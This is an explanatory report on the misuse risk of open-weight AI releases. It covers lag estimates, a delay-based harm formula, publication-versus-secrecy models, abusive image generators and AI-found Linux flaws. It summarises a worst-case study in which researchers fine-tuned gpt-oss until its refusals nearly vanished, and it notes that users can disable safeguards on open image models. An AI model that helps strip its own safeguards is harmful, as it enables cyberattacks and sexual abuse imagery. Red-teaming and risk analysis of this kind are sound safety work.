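Downloading a large model is much easier than running it. Even if a user compresses each of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters to half a byte, the weights fill 1.4 terabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need 18 chips, and the model needs more memory for the text it is processing. Renting three standard eight-chip servers would cost $48 an hour at the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters and uses 40 billion of them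 for each token. That reduces computation, but the computer still has to hold all 753 billion in memory, which takes at least five H100s after the same compression.

Fine-tuning a model of this size takes more memory and skill than running it. Tse and colleagues therefore think the misuse risk from the largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. A person with one gaming computer has to use a smaller model and wait longer for the same performance. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the performance of frontier models within a year or less.

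An attacker can also pay a company to run an open model, which is cheap but less private than running it themselves. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt to break into a simulated company network would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The company running the model could notice the attack, but an attacker who loses one account can use the same model through another host.

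Having the weights doesn't give anyone a laboratory, the materials for a weapon or a way to launder a ransom. AISI's simulated attacks also begin after the attacker has gained initial access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to obtain.

### Calculating the effect of a delay

These advantages add to the harm only if attackers would otherwise have lacked them. We can write the marginal risk of a release as a product:

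added harm = (monthly harm with the model − monthly harm without it) × delay in months

Suppose, using invented numbers, that criminals carry out 10 attacks of some kind each month and would carry out 14 with the model's help. The number of attacks the release adds depends on what would have happened if the developer had kept the weights private.

| Without this release | Delay | Extra attacks caused by the release |
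|---|---|---|
| Attackers already have an equal model | None | 0 |
| A rival publishes an equal model two weeks later | 0.5 months | 2 |
| Open models catch up after five months | 5 months | 20 |
| Attackers have to wait two years | 24 months | 96 |

"They will have it anyway" is therefore a claim about the delay. Someone who says it can still agree that the model is dangerous and that 14 is the right number. If he means that attackers already have an equally capable model, he is claiming that the release adds nothing. If he means only that they will have one in two years, by his own account the release causes 96 attacks.

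An attacker may have several other ways to get an equivalent model, and his delay is the shortest wait among them. If a fraudster would need six years before he could afford to train one, but another company will publish one in five months, his delay is five months. A state that finished training its own last month has no delay. Because a release can help some attackers much more than others, a realistic total would need a separate calculation for each group.

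Some alternatives only partly replace an open model. A criminal who can sometimes get round a closed model's safeguards might manage 12 attacks a month without the release, two fewer than with it. Over a five-month delay, that difference would amount to 10 extra attacks.

A policymaker who doesn't know the delay should not assume it is zero. If the delay is equally likely to be zero or 24 months, the expected number of extra attacks is 48.

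The calculation treats all attacks as equally bad, although a model might make each attack more damaging without making attacks more frequent. It assumes that the four extra attacks a month begin at once, although criminals take time to adopt a tool. It also leaves out the benefits to defenders.

It also assumes that the release makes no difference once the delay is over. Criminals who have spent five months making money with a model may be better organised afterwards, while their victims may have learned to protect themselves. For a rare catastrophe, we would have to use a probability instead of the number of attacks. If a release raised the yearly chance of a disaster from 0.1% to 0.2%, a two-year delay would lower the total chance by about 0.2 percentage points. How much that matters depends on how many people the disaster would kill.

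### How far open models trail closed ones

Nobody can observe the delay directly, because that would require knowing what would have happened without the release. But researchers can measure how long the best open-weight models take to match a closed model. This lag is a reasonable estimate of the delay if a company publishes a model at the frontier and everyone else carries on as before. For example, if open models are five months behind, attackers would otherwise have waited about five months for an equivalent they could download.

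Epoch AI measures the lag with an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The average gap was four months. This test was lenient, since an open model counted as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of random resamplings of the data. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the gap was six months.

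AISI instead tested models on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and on longer attacks against simulated networks. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has its own tests. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025.

| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight models | Lag |
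|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI | Hacking | January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Hacking | DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3, in October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

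These estimates are fairly close to each other, considering how differently the three organisations test, but they don't show a clear trend. AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed, but warned that open models might not reproduce the large jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Epoch's later and slightly longer estimate for GLM-5.3 is consistent with that warning, but it comes from a different test. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) quotes a 2024 Epoch estimate of five to 22 months, depending on the task.

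The true gap between open and closed models may be larger than benchmarks suggest. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance, and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch thinks that developers of open models may tune them more aggressively to public tests. It adds that the leading closed companies don't always release their best models, so the comparison leaves those models out. Benchmarks could also overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosts, some of which may serve a degraded version.

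#### Kimi K3

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes joint tests of Kimi K3 run shortly before Moonshot published its weights. The main test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

Another test used 41 real flaws in software that powers the Chrome browser. The best American models could turn about 20 of them into attacks that run any code the attacker chooses, while K3 could not do this with any of them.

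These results put K3 well behind the frontier but ahead of every earlier open-weight model. The institutes did not estimate these gaps in months. K3 completed the whole network attack without help in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a route for the attacker, so this result is evidence about small, badly protected companies, not about banks. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

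The comparison may understate what K3 offers an attacker, because the institutes tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't do. A closed model would refuse some of a criminal's requests, and the company might ban him, so he could prefer an open model that is several months behind.

### When one developer holds back

The lag also doesn't measure what one publisher of open models could achieve by keeping a model private, since its rivals may be only weeks behind. Moonshot published Kimi K2.5 on 27 January 2026, and it scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's index. Fifteen days later, Z.ai published GLM-5, which scored 146.6. The margin of error is large enough to make the two hard to tell apart. If Moonshot had withheld K2.5, attackers would have waited about two weeks for something similar. In the invented example, that delay would have prevented two attacks.

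Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release. A developer can therefore correctly argue that if it alone held back, it would lose customers and achieve almost nothing.

The reply doesn't show that restraint by everyone would be useless. Suppose three developers have equal models, and attackers would have to wait two years if none of the three published. Each developer expects the other two to publish within weeks, so it reasons that its own decision affects only two attacks. All three publish, and the result is 96 attacks that none of them feels responsible for. Each developer's prediction about the others was right only because the others reasoned the same way.

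Nobody can recall a model that a rival has already published, but a rival that is only expected to publish can still be stopped, for instance by a law or an agreement that binds both companies. The prediction that a rival will publish anyway is therefore a good objection to asking one company to hold back, but a poor one to a rule that covers all companies. It is a somewhat better objection to a rule that covers only one country, because the strongest open-weight models come from several Chinese companies.

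Z.ai has tried a limited form of restraint. Tse and colleagues report that it gave GLM-5.3 first to vetted security partners, then to customers through its own service, and published the weights only after its safety evaluations. It had planned to publish them about two weeks after launch. Two weeks is a short delay by the formula above, and it helps more only if the partners fix something important before the weights are published.

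### The marginal-risk framework

The usual method for judging a release by what it adds dates from February 2024, when Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues published *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They proposed that anyone who claims an open model is dangerous should take six steps:

1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out.
2. Establish how large the risk already is without open models.
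3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Give evidence of the risk that open models add.
5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied these steps to earlier studies of misuse, from phishing to biological weapons, and found that the studies did too little to establish the added risk. For example, showing that a model can explain how to grow a pathogen proves little about added risk if a search engine finds the same explanation.

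Developers have since made more of these comparisons, though Tse and colleagues complain that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools. Researchers have also measured the lag, but they are much further from measuring harm, and nobody can supply real values for the 14 and the 10 in the formula for hacking or biology. The six steps also don't explicitly cover how long the added risk would last, which is the main dispute when someone says that attackers will get the model anyway.

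### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran one of the most detailed tests of a single release before it published its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. Most developers had only counted how often a model refused harmful requests, which reveals little about what an attacker could do by retraining it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead tried to make the larger version of gpt-oss as dangerous as possible, which they call malicious fine-tuning.

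They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, strong training software, the ability to collect data on harmful tasks, and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars. They assumed that this attacker could do a lot of extra training on gpt-oss but could not build a model of that quality from scratch.

The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell almost to zero, and it did as well as before on a general science test. For biology, they trained it to search the web while answering questions. Their data included public and internal question sets, and laboratory procedures in which gpt-oss had to find mistakes inserted by o3, another OpenAI model.

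For hacking, the researchers used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. The model had a set of hacking tools and a web browser, and the researchers blocked every site they knew contained solutions.

They compared the results with those of o3, a closed model. In the biology tests they used a version of o3 that did not refuse, to represent an attacker who had got round its safeguards. They also compared gpt-oss's biology results with those of three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

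| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten practical knowledge in biology | One point better | Similar to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished procedures | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio | Similar on average | About 3–5 points better than DeepSeek with web search |
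| Professional hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both scored zero without hints | Not compared |

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding web search. gpt-oss had scored almost zero on the long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. After these changes, it scored higher than the experts, who got 20%. It was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

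Extra training in hacking hardly improved the model's performance. It failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up too soon, which the training did not fix. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional challenges. An attacker could make that many attempts while searching public code for flaws, but somebody would probably notice them on a live system.

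The researchers concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish. OpenAI was judging its own product, but some weaknesses of the study made the release look riskier than it was. The researchers did not give the rival open models the same malicious training, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do. Other weaknesses made the release look safer than it was, including the small amount of specialised training data and the simple tools. Most of the tests were harmless substitutes for the real tasks, and their scores cannot be converted into a number of attacks.

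The argument depends on the assumption that the attacker could not train such a model himself. If he could, the release would save him time and money but give him little else. It is more plausible that he lacks the skill than that he lacks the money. Epoch AI puts the training compute of the larger gpt-oss model at 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. On the assumptions used earlier for GPT-4, that comes to 3.4 million chip-hours, or $6.8 million.

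The cost of the final run was already in the seven figures, although experiments and failed runs might raise the total to $20 million. If costs fall threefold a year, the same run would have cost about $2.3 million by August 2026. An attacker with that budget would still need specialists.

The findings on hacking are now out of date. Wallace and colleagues wrote that every model they had evaluated was well below the level of hacking ability that OpenAI calls High. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution. Four months later, Z.ai published GLM-5.2, which did about as well on AISI's short tasks. Repeating the 2025 study on a current open model could therefore lead to a different conclusion.

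Wallace and colleagues also warned that a series of open releases could gradually raise risk to a dangerous level even if no single release made a clear difference. If each of ten releases raised the number of attacks by 5% over the one before, the total would rise by 63%, yet every release could pass a test that compared it only with its predecessor. They therefore recommend considering a model's absolute risk as well as its marginal risk.

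### Sexual images and child abuse

Researchers can observe the harm from image generators directly instead of inferring it from test scores. In August 2022 Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, a model that turns written descriptions into pictures and runs on a good home computer. Its best-known closed rival, OpenAI's DALL-E 2, blocked sexual content, but users of Stable Diffusion could switch off its filter and fine-tune the model on any pictures they liked.

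The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child abuse imagery and has it taken down, examined one dark-web forum in 2023. Users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images there in a month. The IWF's analysts assessed the 11,108 they thought most likely to be illegal and judged that 2,978 broke UK law. They reported that offenders could legally download everything they needed and produce images offline, where no one could detect them. The IWF later began finding realistic videos too, 13 in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025.

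These figures cover only what the IWF found, and they don't separate open tools from closed ones. The evidence that open models matter comes from Bengio and colleagues, who report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common way to make AI-generated child abuse imagery.

In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford found nearly 35,000 such modified models available for download, made to produce images of particular people. They had been downloaded almost 15 million times since late 2022. Of these models, 96% targeted women, from international celebrities to people with small Instagram followings. Someone with a powerful home computer can make one in 15 minutes from as few as 20 photographs of the person. The download count doesn't measure how many abusive images were made, and some people may have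 downloaded many models, but this market is much larger than any documented for criminal text models.

Without open models, there would still have been some harm each month, because abusers were using photo editors and face-swapping programs years earlier. The delay is harder to judge. Stability AI's chief executive put the cost of training Stable Diffusion at about $600,000, so another company would probably have published a similar model before long. If only Stability AI had withheld its model, the delay might have been just a few months. But the offenders in these studies were adapting published models, and there is little sign that any of them trained one from scratch, even at that price. If every company had withheld its weights, many offenders would have had to wait much longer.

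In August 2024 Runway, which had helped develop Stable Diffusion, deleted its copy of version 1.5 from Hugging Face. By then it was too late to withdraw the model, and another user uploaded a duplicate to the same site.

Closed models can cause similar harm if their owners allow it. In January 2026, people used xAI's Grok to make sexualised images of real women on a very large scale. xAI restricted the feature after a public outcry, but nobody can restrict the copies of Stable Diffusion on people's own computers.

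## When publication helps defenders more than attackers

Publishing a dangerous model or piece of research can also help people defend themselves, which the delay calculation leaves out. Researchers argued over this in 2019, after OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write plausible text. OpenAI held back the weights of the larger versions because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews and fake news. It described its staged release as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, where researchers often tell a software maker about a flaw before they tell the public.

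OpenAI's critics also borrowed arguments from computer security. A University of Washington team published Grover, a model designed to write fake news, partly because they thought malicious actors could easily build one and defenders needed to study the threat. Two master's students at Brown University published their own version of GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile. One of them objected that software researchers often delay publication by only about a month, while OpenAI had waited several months.

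In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examined whether these lessons from software apply to AI. They considered only deliberate misuse and left out benefits of publishing research such as economic growth and scientific progress. A discovery could therefore help attackers more than defenders and still be worth publishing.

### What the balance depends on

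Publication helps attackers less if they would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from each other. Researchers often add that another team will soon publish the same result, but Shevlane and Dafoe would leave this out of the decision. They want researchers to ask what decision the whole field should make. The three developers in the earlier example would then have to consider the combined effect of their releases.

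Shevlane and Dafoe also warn against considering only the most capable attackers. A government may employ people who can reproduce a discovery, but many other attackers have less talent and computing power.

Attackers also have to be able to use what they read. Some publications contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without a large investment in equipment and further knowledge. The attackers who gain most can apply the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it themselves, a position Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". For a large open-weight model, a criminal group that can rent servers is in this zone. A state that already has an equally good model gains little, as does someone without the skill and hardware to run the released one.

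The same questions apply to defenders. A warning is redundant if everyone can already see how criminals might misuse a technology. A company with many AI researchers, such as Facebook, may discover a defensive technique without outside help. Publication is more useful if it brings in people who would not otherwise have worked on the problem.

Publishing a flaw helps defenders only if a fix exists and people adopt it. Programmers can often patch a software flaw within weeks, and many computers install the patch automatically. A website's owner can protect every visitor at once. Physical locks are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key. The only simple and fully effective remedy was to give up master keys, and owners would have had to change their locks one building at a time.

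Publication may not help defenders when no fix exists. Scientists still have no vaccine against HIV, so publishing a way to make a similarly difficult virus might not lead to any protection. Knowledge useful for attack may also be useless for defence. The design of a uranium centrifuge, for example, doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. Publishing defensive knowledge can also help attackers, who can learn from the design of a detection system how to evade it.

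#### Why AI may differ from software

Shevlane and Dafoe are cautious mainly because AI misuse often exploits social habits, which are harder to change than code. In 2019, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive over the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which nobody would want to "patch" even if they could. Warning the public about fake text can also do harm, because people may stop believing true reports.

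Software that detects AI-generated material may help defenders, but attackers can train their systems to evade it. Grover's developers used a detector to filter out the most obvious fakes and found that the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. Detecting fake voices reliably might also require somebody to monitor private calls, and the detector would sometimes flag genuine calls.

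Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication would worsen security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They reason from examples and do not measure harm. Their argument about social habits is weaker for models that find software flaws, because programmers can patch those flaws, but patching one flaw does not stop the model from finding others.

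### A simple model of publication

Suppose a share q of attackers already knows about a flaw. If nobody publishes it, defenders will have a fix in place after L months. If somebody publishes it, the remaining attackers will start using it after A months and defenders will have a fix in place after F months, where F is greater than A. One unit of harm is the harm all the attackers together would cause in a month.

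If the flaw stays secret, the attackers who know about it cause harm of qL. If somebody publishes it, they can continue for F months, and the others can attack from month A until month F. The total is then:

qF + (1 − q)(F − A) = (F − A) + qA

Publication therefore reduces harm when (F − A) + qA is less than qL. The table applies this to three invented cases.

| | q | L | A | F | Harm if published | Harm if secret |
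|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | 20% | 24 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Slow-to-fix hazard that few attackers know | 1% | 120 | 6 | 36 | 30.1 | 1.2 |
| The same hazard, known to more attackers | 30% | 120 | 6 | 36 | 31.8 | 36 |

Publishing the software flaw is better because it gives the other 80% of attackers only six weeks to use it and stops the first 20% almost two years earlier. Publishing the slow-to-fix hazard is worse because, to stop a very small group, it gives almost everyone a weapon for two and a half years. Publication is the better choice when the share of attackers who already know exceeds (F − A) ÷ (L − A), which is about 6% for the software flaw and 26% for the slow-to-fix hazard.

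This makes the claim that attackers already have dangerous AI more precise. A high q favours publication only if publication brings the fix forward. Otherwise, F equals L and the inequality can never hold. In that case, if 90% of attackers already had the capability, publishing it would only give it to the other 10%. If all of them had it, publication would make no difference.

#### Telling the defenders first

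A third choice is to tell only the people who can fix the flaw. If they take P months and nobody leaks the information, the harm is qP. In the software example, private notice is better than publication if the vendor takes less than eight months. For the slow-to-fix hazard with q at 30%, private notice is better even if the defenders take up to 106 months, almost three times as long as they would take after publication. Publication can therefore be better than silence but worse than private notice.

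Private notice can fail if the vendor ignores it, if the information leaks or if nobody knows whom to tell. Security researchers often deal with slow vendors by setting a deadline, commonly 90 days, after which they publish.

The model is an illustration, and its results depend on its assumptions. It treats all attackers as equally harmful, although one spy may do more damage than a thousand vandals. It holds q constant, although more attackers may discover the flaw while it remains secret. It also assumes that the fix works perfectly and reaches everyone on the same day, and that attackers who cannot use this flaw do not switch to another. It leaves out the other benefits of publication.

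### The record of software flaws

Researchers have measured several of these quantities for software, including how much faster vendors respond when a flaw is public. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Krishnan and colleagues used records from CERT, a centre that coordinates reports of flaws, and the security site SecurityFocus. They estimated that disclosure makes a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws, and open-source vendors were faster than closed-source ones.

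If a vendor had a constant 10% chance of releasing a patch each month, the average wait would be ten months. Raising that chance to 25% would cut the wait to four months. That improvement is much smaller than the one in the software example, where publication cut the wait from 24 months to two. With L at 10, F at 4 and A at half a month, publication would reduce harm only if at least about 37% of attackers already knew about the flaw. The benefit would be larger for a flaw that the vendor would not otherwise have heard about.

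Users also have to install a patch, and publishing attack code may not make them do so sooner. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute's analysis of 473 exploited flaws. When somebody published working exploit code (a program that uses the flaw to attack) before a patch existed, criminals got a critical head start, but companies did not fix the problem any more urgently. This does not contradict Arora and colleagues, who studied how publishing the flaw itself, rather than exploit code, affected when vendors released patches.

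#### Attacks before and after disclosure

A zero-day flaw is one for which the vendor has not yet published a patch, though some researchers use the term for any flaw that is not yet public. *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (2013) summarises a 2012 study in which Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras looked for attacks that had begun before the flaw became public. They had records of about 300 million files downloaded onto 11 million computers running Symantec's security software. They identified malicious files that exploited known flaws, then checked whether any had appeared before the flaw was disclosed.

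A study of 11 million computers found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. The attacks lasted an average of 312 days before disclosure, and in one case 30 months, so attackers can use a flaw secretly for a long time. But 15 of the 18 flaws affected fewer than 1,000 of the computers each, and the volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000-fold after disclosure. Among flaws that attackers began to exploit only after disclosure, 42% were under attack within 30 days.

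These results count against immediate publication. If attacks increase 100-fold once every attacker knows about a flaw, the earlier attacks were only 1% of the potential volume. With q at 1% in the software example, publication would cause 1.5 units of harm and secrecy only 0.24.

But volume is a crude measure of harm. Bilge and Dumitras counted variants of malicious files, some of which may have been repackaged copies of the same attack. Stuxnet, a program that attacked industrial control systems, used one of the flaws they studied, and an attack of that kind can matter more than thousands of ordinary infections. The study also omits zero-day attacks that nobody ever discovered and any that began before February 2008, when its records start.

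#### How often two people find the same flaw

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study from the American research organisation RAND, estimates how long a secret software flaw stays secret. The data cover more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016 and came from a private group that develops exploits, known by the pseudonym BUSBY. In a typical year, other people found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in the group's stockpile. The figure was 0.87% over 90 days and 40% over the whole 14 years.

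Later that year, *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) reported a rediscovery rate of 12.7% for more than 2,600 flaws. It used bug reports for Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL, and counted a rediscovery when two parties reported the same flaw. The rates were 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. OpenSSL had only two rediscoveries among 57 flaws.

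An earlier version of this study gave higher figures, which The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* reported as 15% to 20% within a year. The researchers then found that many of the apparent duplicates in Chrome's records came from Google's automatic testing system or from one person reporting the same flaw twice. They removed these and checked the rest by hand, which lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox.

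The revised rate is still about twice RAND's, probably because the two teams studied different flaws, found by different people. Ablon and Bogart suggest that groups building secret exploits look for different flaws from researchers who report bugs, and use different techniques. Herr and colleagues could count rediscoveries only between the first report and the public fix, because people have little reason to report a flaw after that. More than 60% of rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report.

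Both studies measure the share of flaws that somebody else finds, while q in the model is the share of attackers who know about a particular flaw. If there is a 12.7% chance that a group of attackers has found the flaw, and that group causes a tenth of all attacks, the expected q is only about 1.3%. With RAND's rate, it is about 0.6%. The choice between RAND's figure and Harvard's therefore matters less than who the other discoverers are and how much harm they do.

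Neither team could observe that directly, because an intelligence service that finds a flaw and keeps quiet would not appear in either study. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that RAND's dataset is small and possibly unusual, and that how often secret flaws become public is not quite critics' main concern. Herr and colleagues mention a leak of hacking tools from the US National Security Agency in which one of five serious flaws had already turned up elsewhere, but they warn against inferring a rate from it.

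Ablon and Bogart also estimated that an exploit survives for an average of 6.9 years after the flaw's discovery. Such a long life makes secrecy more dangerous if even a few attackers know about the flaw. If L is 83 months and the other software values are unchanged, publication reduces harm once q exceeds 1.8%. Ablon and Bogart present the low rate of rediscovery as an argument for secrecy and the long life as an argument for disclosure, and say the choice depends on the policymaker's tolerance for risk.

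#### The shrinking time to attack

Attackers have become much faster since most of these studies. Google's security researchers publish an average "time to exploit", the number of days from the release of a patch to the start of attacks. The average was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates it at minus seven days, which means attackers routinely begin before a patch exists.

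Minus seven days is not a valid value for A in the model, because attackers cannot learn from a publication that has not happened. In many of these cases, attackers presumably found the flaw themselves, which is evidence of a higher q and strengthens the case for telling the vendor quickly.

The time from publication to known attacks is a better guide to A. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) measures how long a published flaw takes to reach the US government's list of flaws under attack. The median fell from 8.5 days to 5.0, and the mean from 61.0 to 28.5. The number of severe new flaws with confirmed attacks rose from 71 in 2024 to 146 in 2025, though that was only 0.8% of the number disclosed. Google and Rapid7 both sell security services and can count only attacks that somebody notices.

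Slow defenders weaken the case for publication more than fast attackers do. If A fell to zero in the software example, harm after publication would rise only from 1.6 to 2.0, still well below the 4.8 under secrecy. But if vendors and users together took more than 5.2 months to put the patch in place, publication would do more harm than secrecy.

The record strongly supports telling vendors about flaws and publishing when a patch is ready. Support is much weaker for publishing a flaw before anyone can fix it, which is closer to releasing a dangerous model and hoping that defences will follow.

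### Publishing a flaw, a method or a working model

A notice about a software flaw describes one mistake in one program. A research paper may describe a method for finding many such mistakes, and a released model may find them for someone who has never read the paper. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that scientific insights are especially useful to capable people who could not quite have discovered them on their own, code to less capable people, and weights to those who cannot afford to train a model. The table applies this to hacking.

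| Publication | Attackers who gain most | What defenders have to do |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in one program | Those who can write an exploit but had not found the flaw | Write one patch and get users to install it |
| A method for finding flaws | Skilled groups that can turn a paper into a working tool | Apply the method to their own software, or write software differently |
| A working model that finds flaws | Groups that can run the model but could not train it | Use it, or something as good, on all the software that matters and fix what it finds |

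A single patch cannot protect against a released model. Suppose a model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software and defenders can fix 50 a month. They will need 20 months to fix them all, and the average flaw will stay open for ten months. The total exposure is 10,000 flaw-months, compared with two for the single flaw in the earlier example.

Giving defenders the model first, known as trusted access, can greatly reduce this exposure if the lead is long enough. With a ten-month lead, they would fix half the flaws before the release. The other 500 would stay open for an average of five months afterward, for a total of 2,500 flaw-months, a quarter of the original exposure. A two-week lead, about what Z.ai planned for GLM-5.3, would reduce the exposure by only 5%. These figures hold only if no attacker gets early access and programmers add no new flaws.

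Tools for finding flaws can still favour defenders in the long run. Software companies already use fuzzers, programs that feed junk data into other software until it crashes. Google runs its fuzzers on development versions of Chrome, so it can find some flaws before most users have the code, while attackers have to wait for a version they can obtain. But Herr and colleagues add that a widely available tool is also more likely to reach malicious parties.

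The outcome depends partly on how many flaws a program has. If it has only a few, a good tool could help its makers remove nearly all of them. If flaws are so common that an attacker can always find another, each patch protects users only modestly. Ablon and Bogart could not tell whether the low overlap in their data meant that flaws were very common or very hard to find.

Some flaws will never be fixed because the vendor no longer maintains the product. Ablon and Bogart call these flaws "immortal." A model that finds them helps attackers immediately, while the product's owner can only disconnect or replace it. Abusive image generators raise a similar problem, since a woman whose photographs are online cannot install a patch that stops a stranger from using them.

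Publishing a model also lets outside researchers look for weaknesses in its safeguards, which is the other benefit supporters of open release claim. Malicious users have no reason to install a corrected version of an open-weight model, but the research can still improve the safeguards on later models and on services whose operators want them to work.

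## Attack and defence with AI in computer security and biology

Programmers can sometimes repair a software flaw in an afternoon and send the repair to millions of computers overnight, but no health service can vaccinate a country that fast. In the publication model, the harm depends heavily on how long defenders take to put a fix in place. AI could therefore favour defenders in computer security and attackers in biology, even if it gave both sides equally good advice in each field.

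### From a flaw to an installed patch

A recently reported flaw in Linux, the operating system on most web servers, shows that widely used versions of a program can remain vulnerable after its developers release a repair. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), the flaw had been in the code since version 4.4, released in January 2016. An Anthropic employee reported it, and the company said Claude had written a working attack that takes full control of certain servers. Linux's developers released a four-line repair in mid-October 2026, but at the end of the month Ubuntu and Red Hat, which package Linux for many businesses, still listed their versions as vulnerable. One researcher counted about 2.1 million servers reachable through the affected feature and saw signs that somebody was already searching for them. Hackaday knew of no mass attacks by 6 November.

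AI has made finding software flaws much cheaper. In October OpenAI ran an unreleased model on the core of Linux for ten days. Hackaday reports that the model produced 948 working attacks that give an ordinary user full control of the machine, at about $1,279 each. The hacking contest Pwn2Own has paid $20,000 for one such attack. An attacker with a similar model could find flaws for the same price, but would need some access to the victim's machine before using them. OpenAI said it was reporting the flaws to Linux's developers.

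During those ten days, contributors patched more than 100 other Linux flaws of this type and discussed about 300 more in public. Hackaday reports that the developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, have seen researchers independently discover bugs that AI tools had already found. If such overlap is becoming common, the rediscovery rates that RAND and Harvard researchers published in 2017 are too low for flaws that AI can find, and keeping those flaws secret is riskier than it was.

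An attacker still has to turn a flaw into an attack that works on a particular target. *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on*, by the security company Hacktron, describes two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. An attack built for one system rarely works on another, but Hacktron found that frontier models could adapt it to a new target in hours. The open-weight models Hacktron tested failed, though it expects that gap to narrow.

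Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the PHP flaws on 17 October, four days before they became public. Attackers later took control of 24 firewalls. Investigators found signs of AI-assisted tools on the attackers' machines but no direct evidence that AI had written the exploit.

Defenders can also use AI to write patches, but people still have to check and distribute them. Microsoft had fixed more than 5,100 flaws in 2026 by mid-November, compared with an average of about 100 a month the year before. Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) reports that Oracle moved from quarterly to monthly security updates, and that the US standards agency NIST stopped analysing every new flaw in detail because it could not keep pace.

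AI helps least with installing fixes. In October a researcher showed that eMudhra, an Indian company, had used easily guessed keys for certificates that confirm a website's identity. Google blocked the certificates in Chrome within two hours of the report, and Mozilla blocked them in Firefox within three. Hackaday expects software other than browsers to take far longer. A patch for Plex, a program for streaming films from a home computer, was available from early August, but Hacktron reports that by October attackers were using the flaws it fixed to install cryptocurrency miners.

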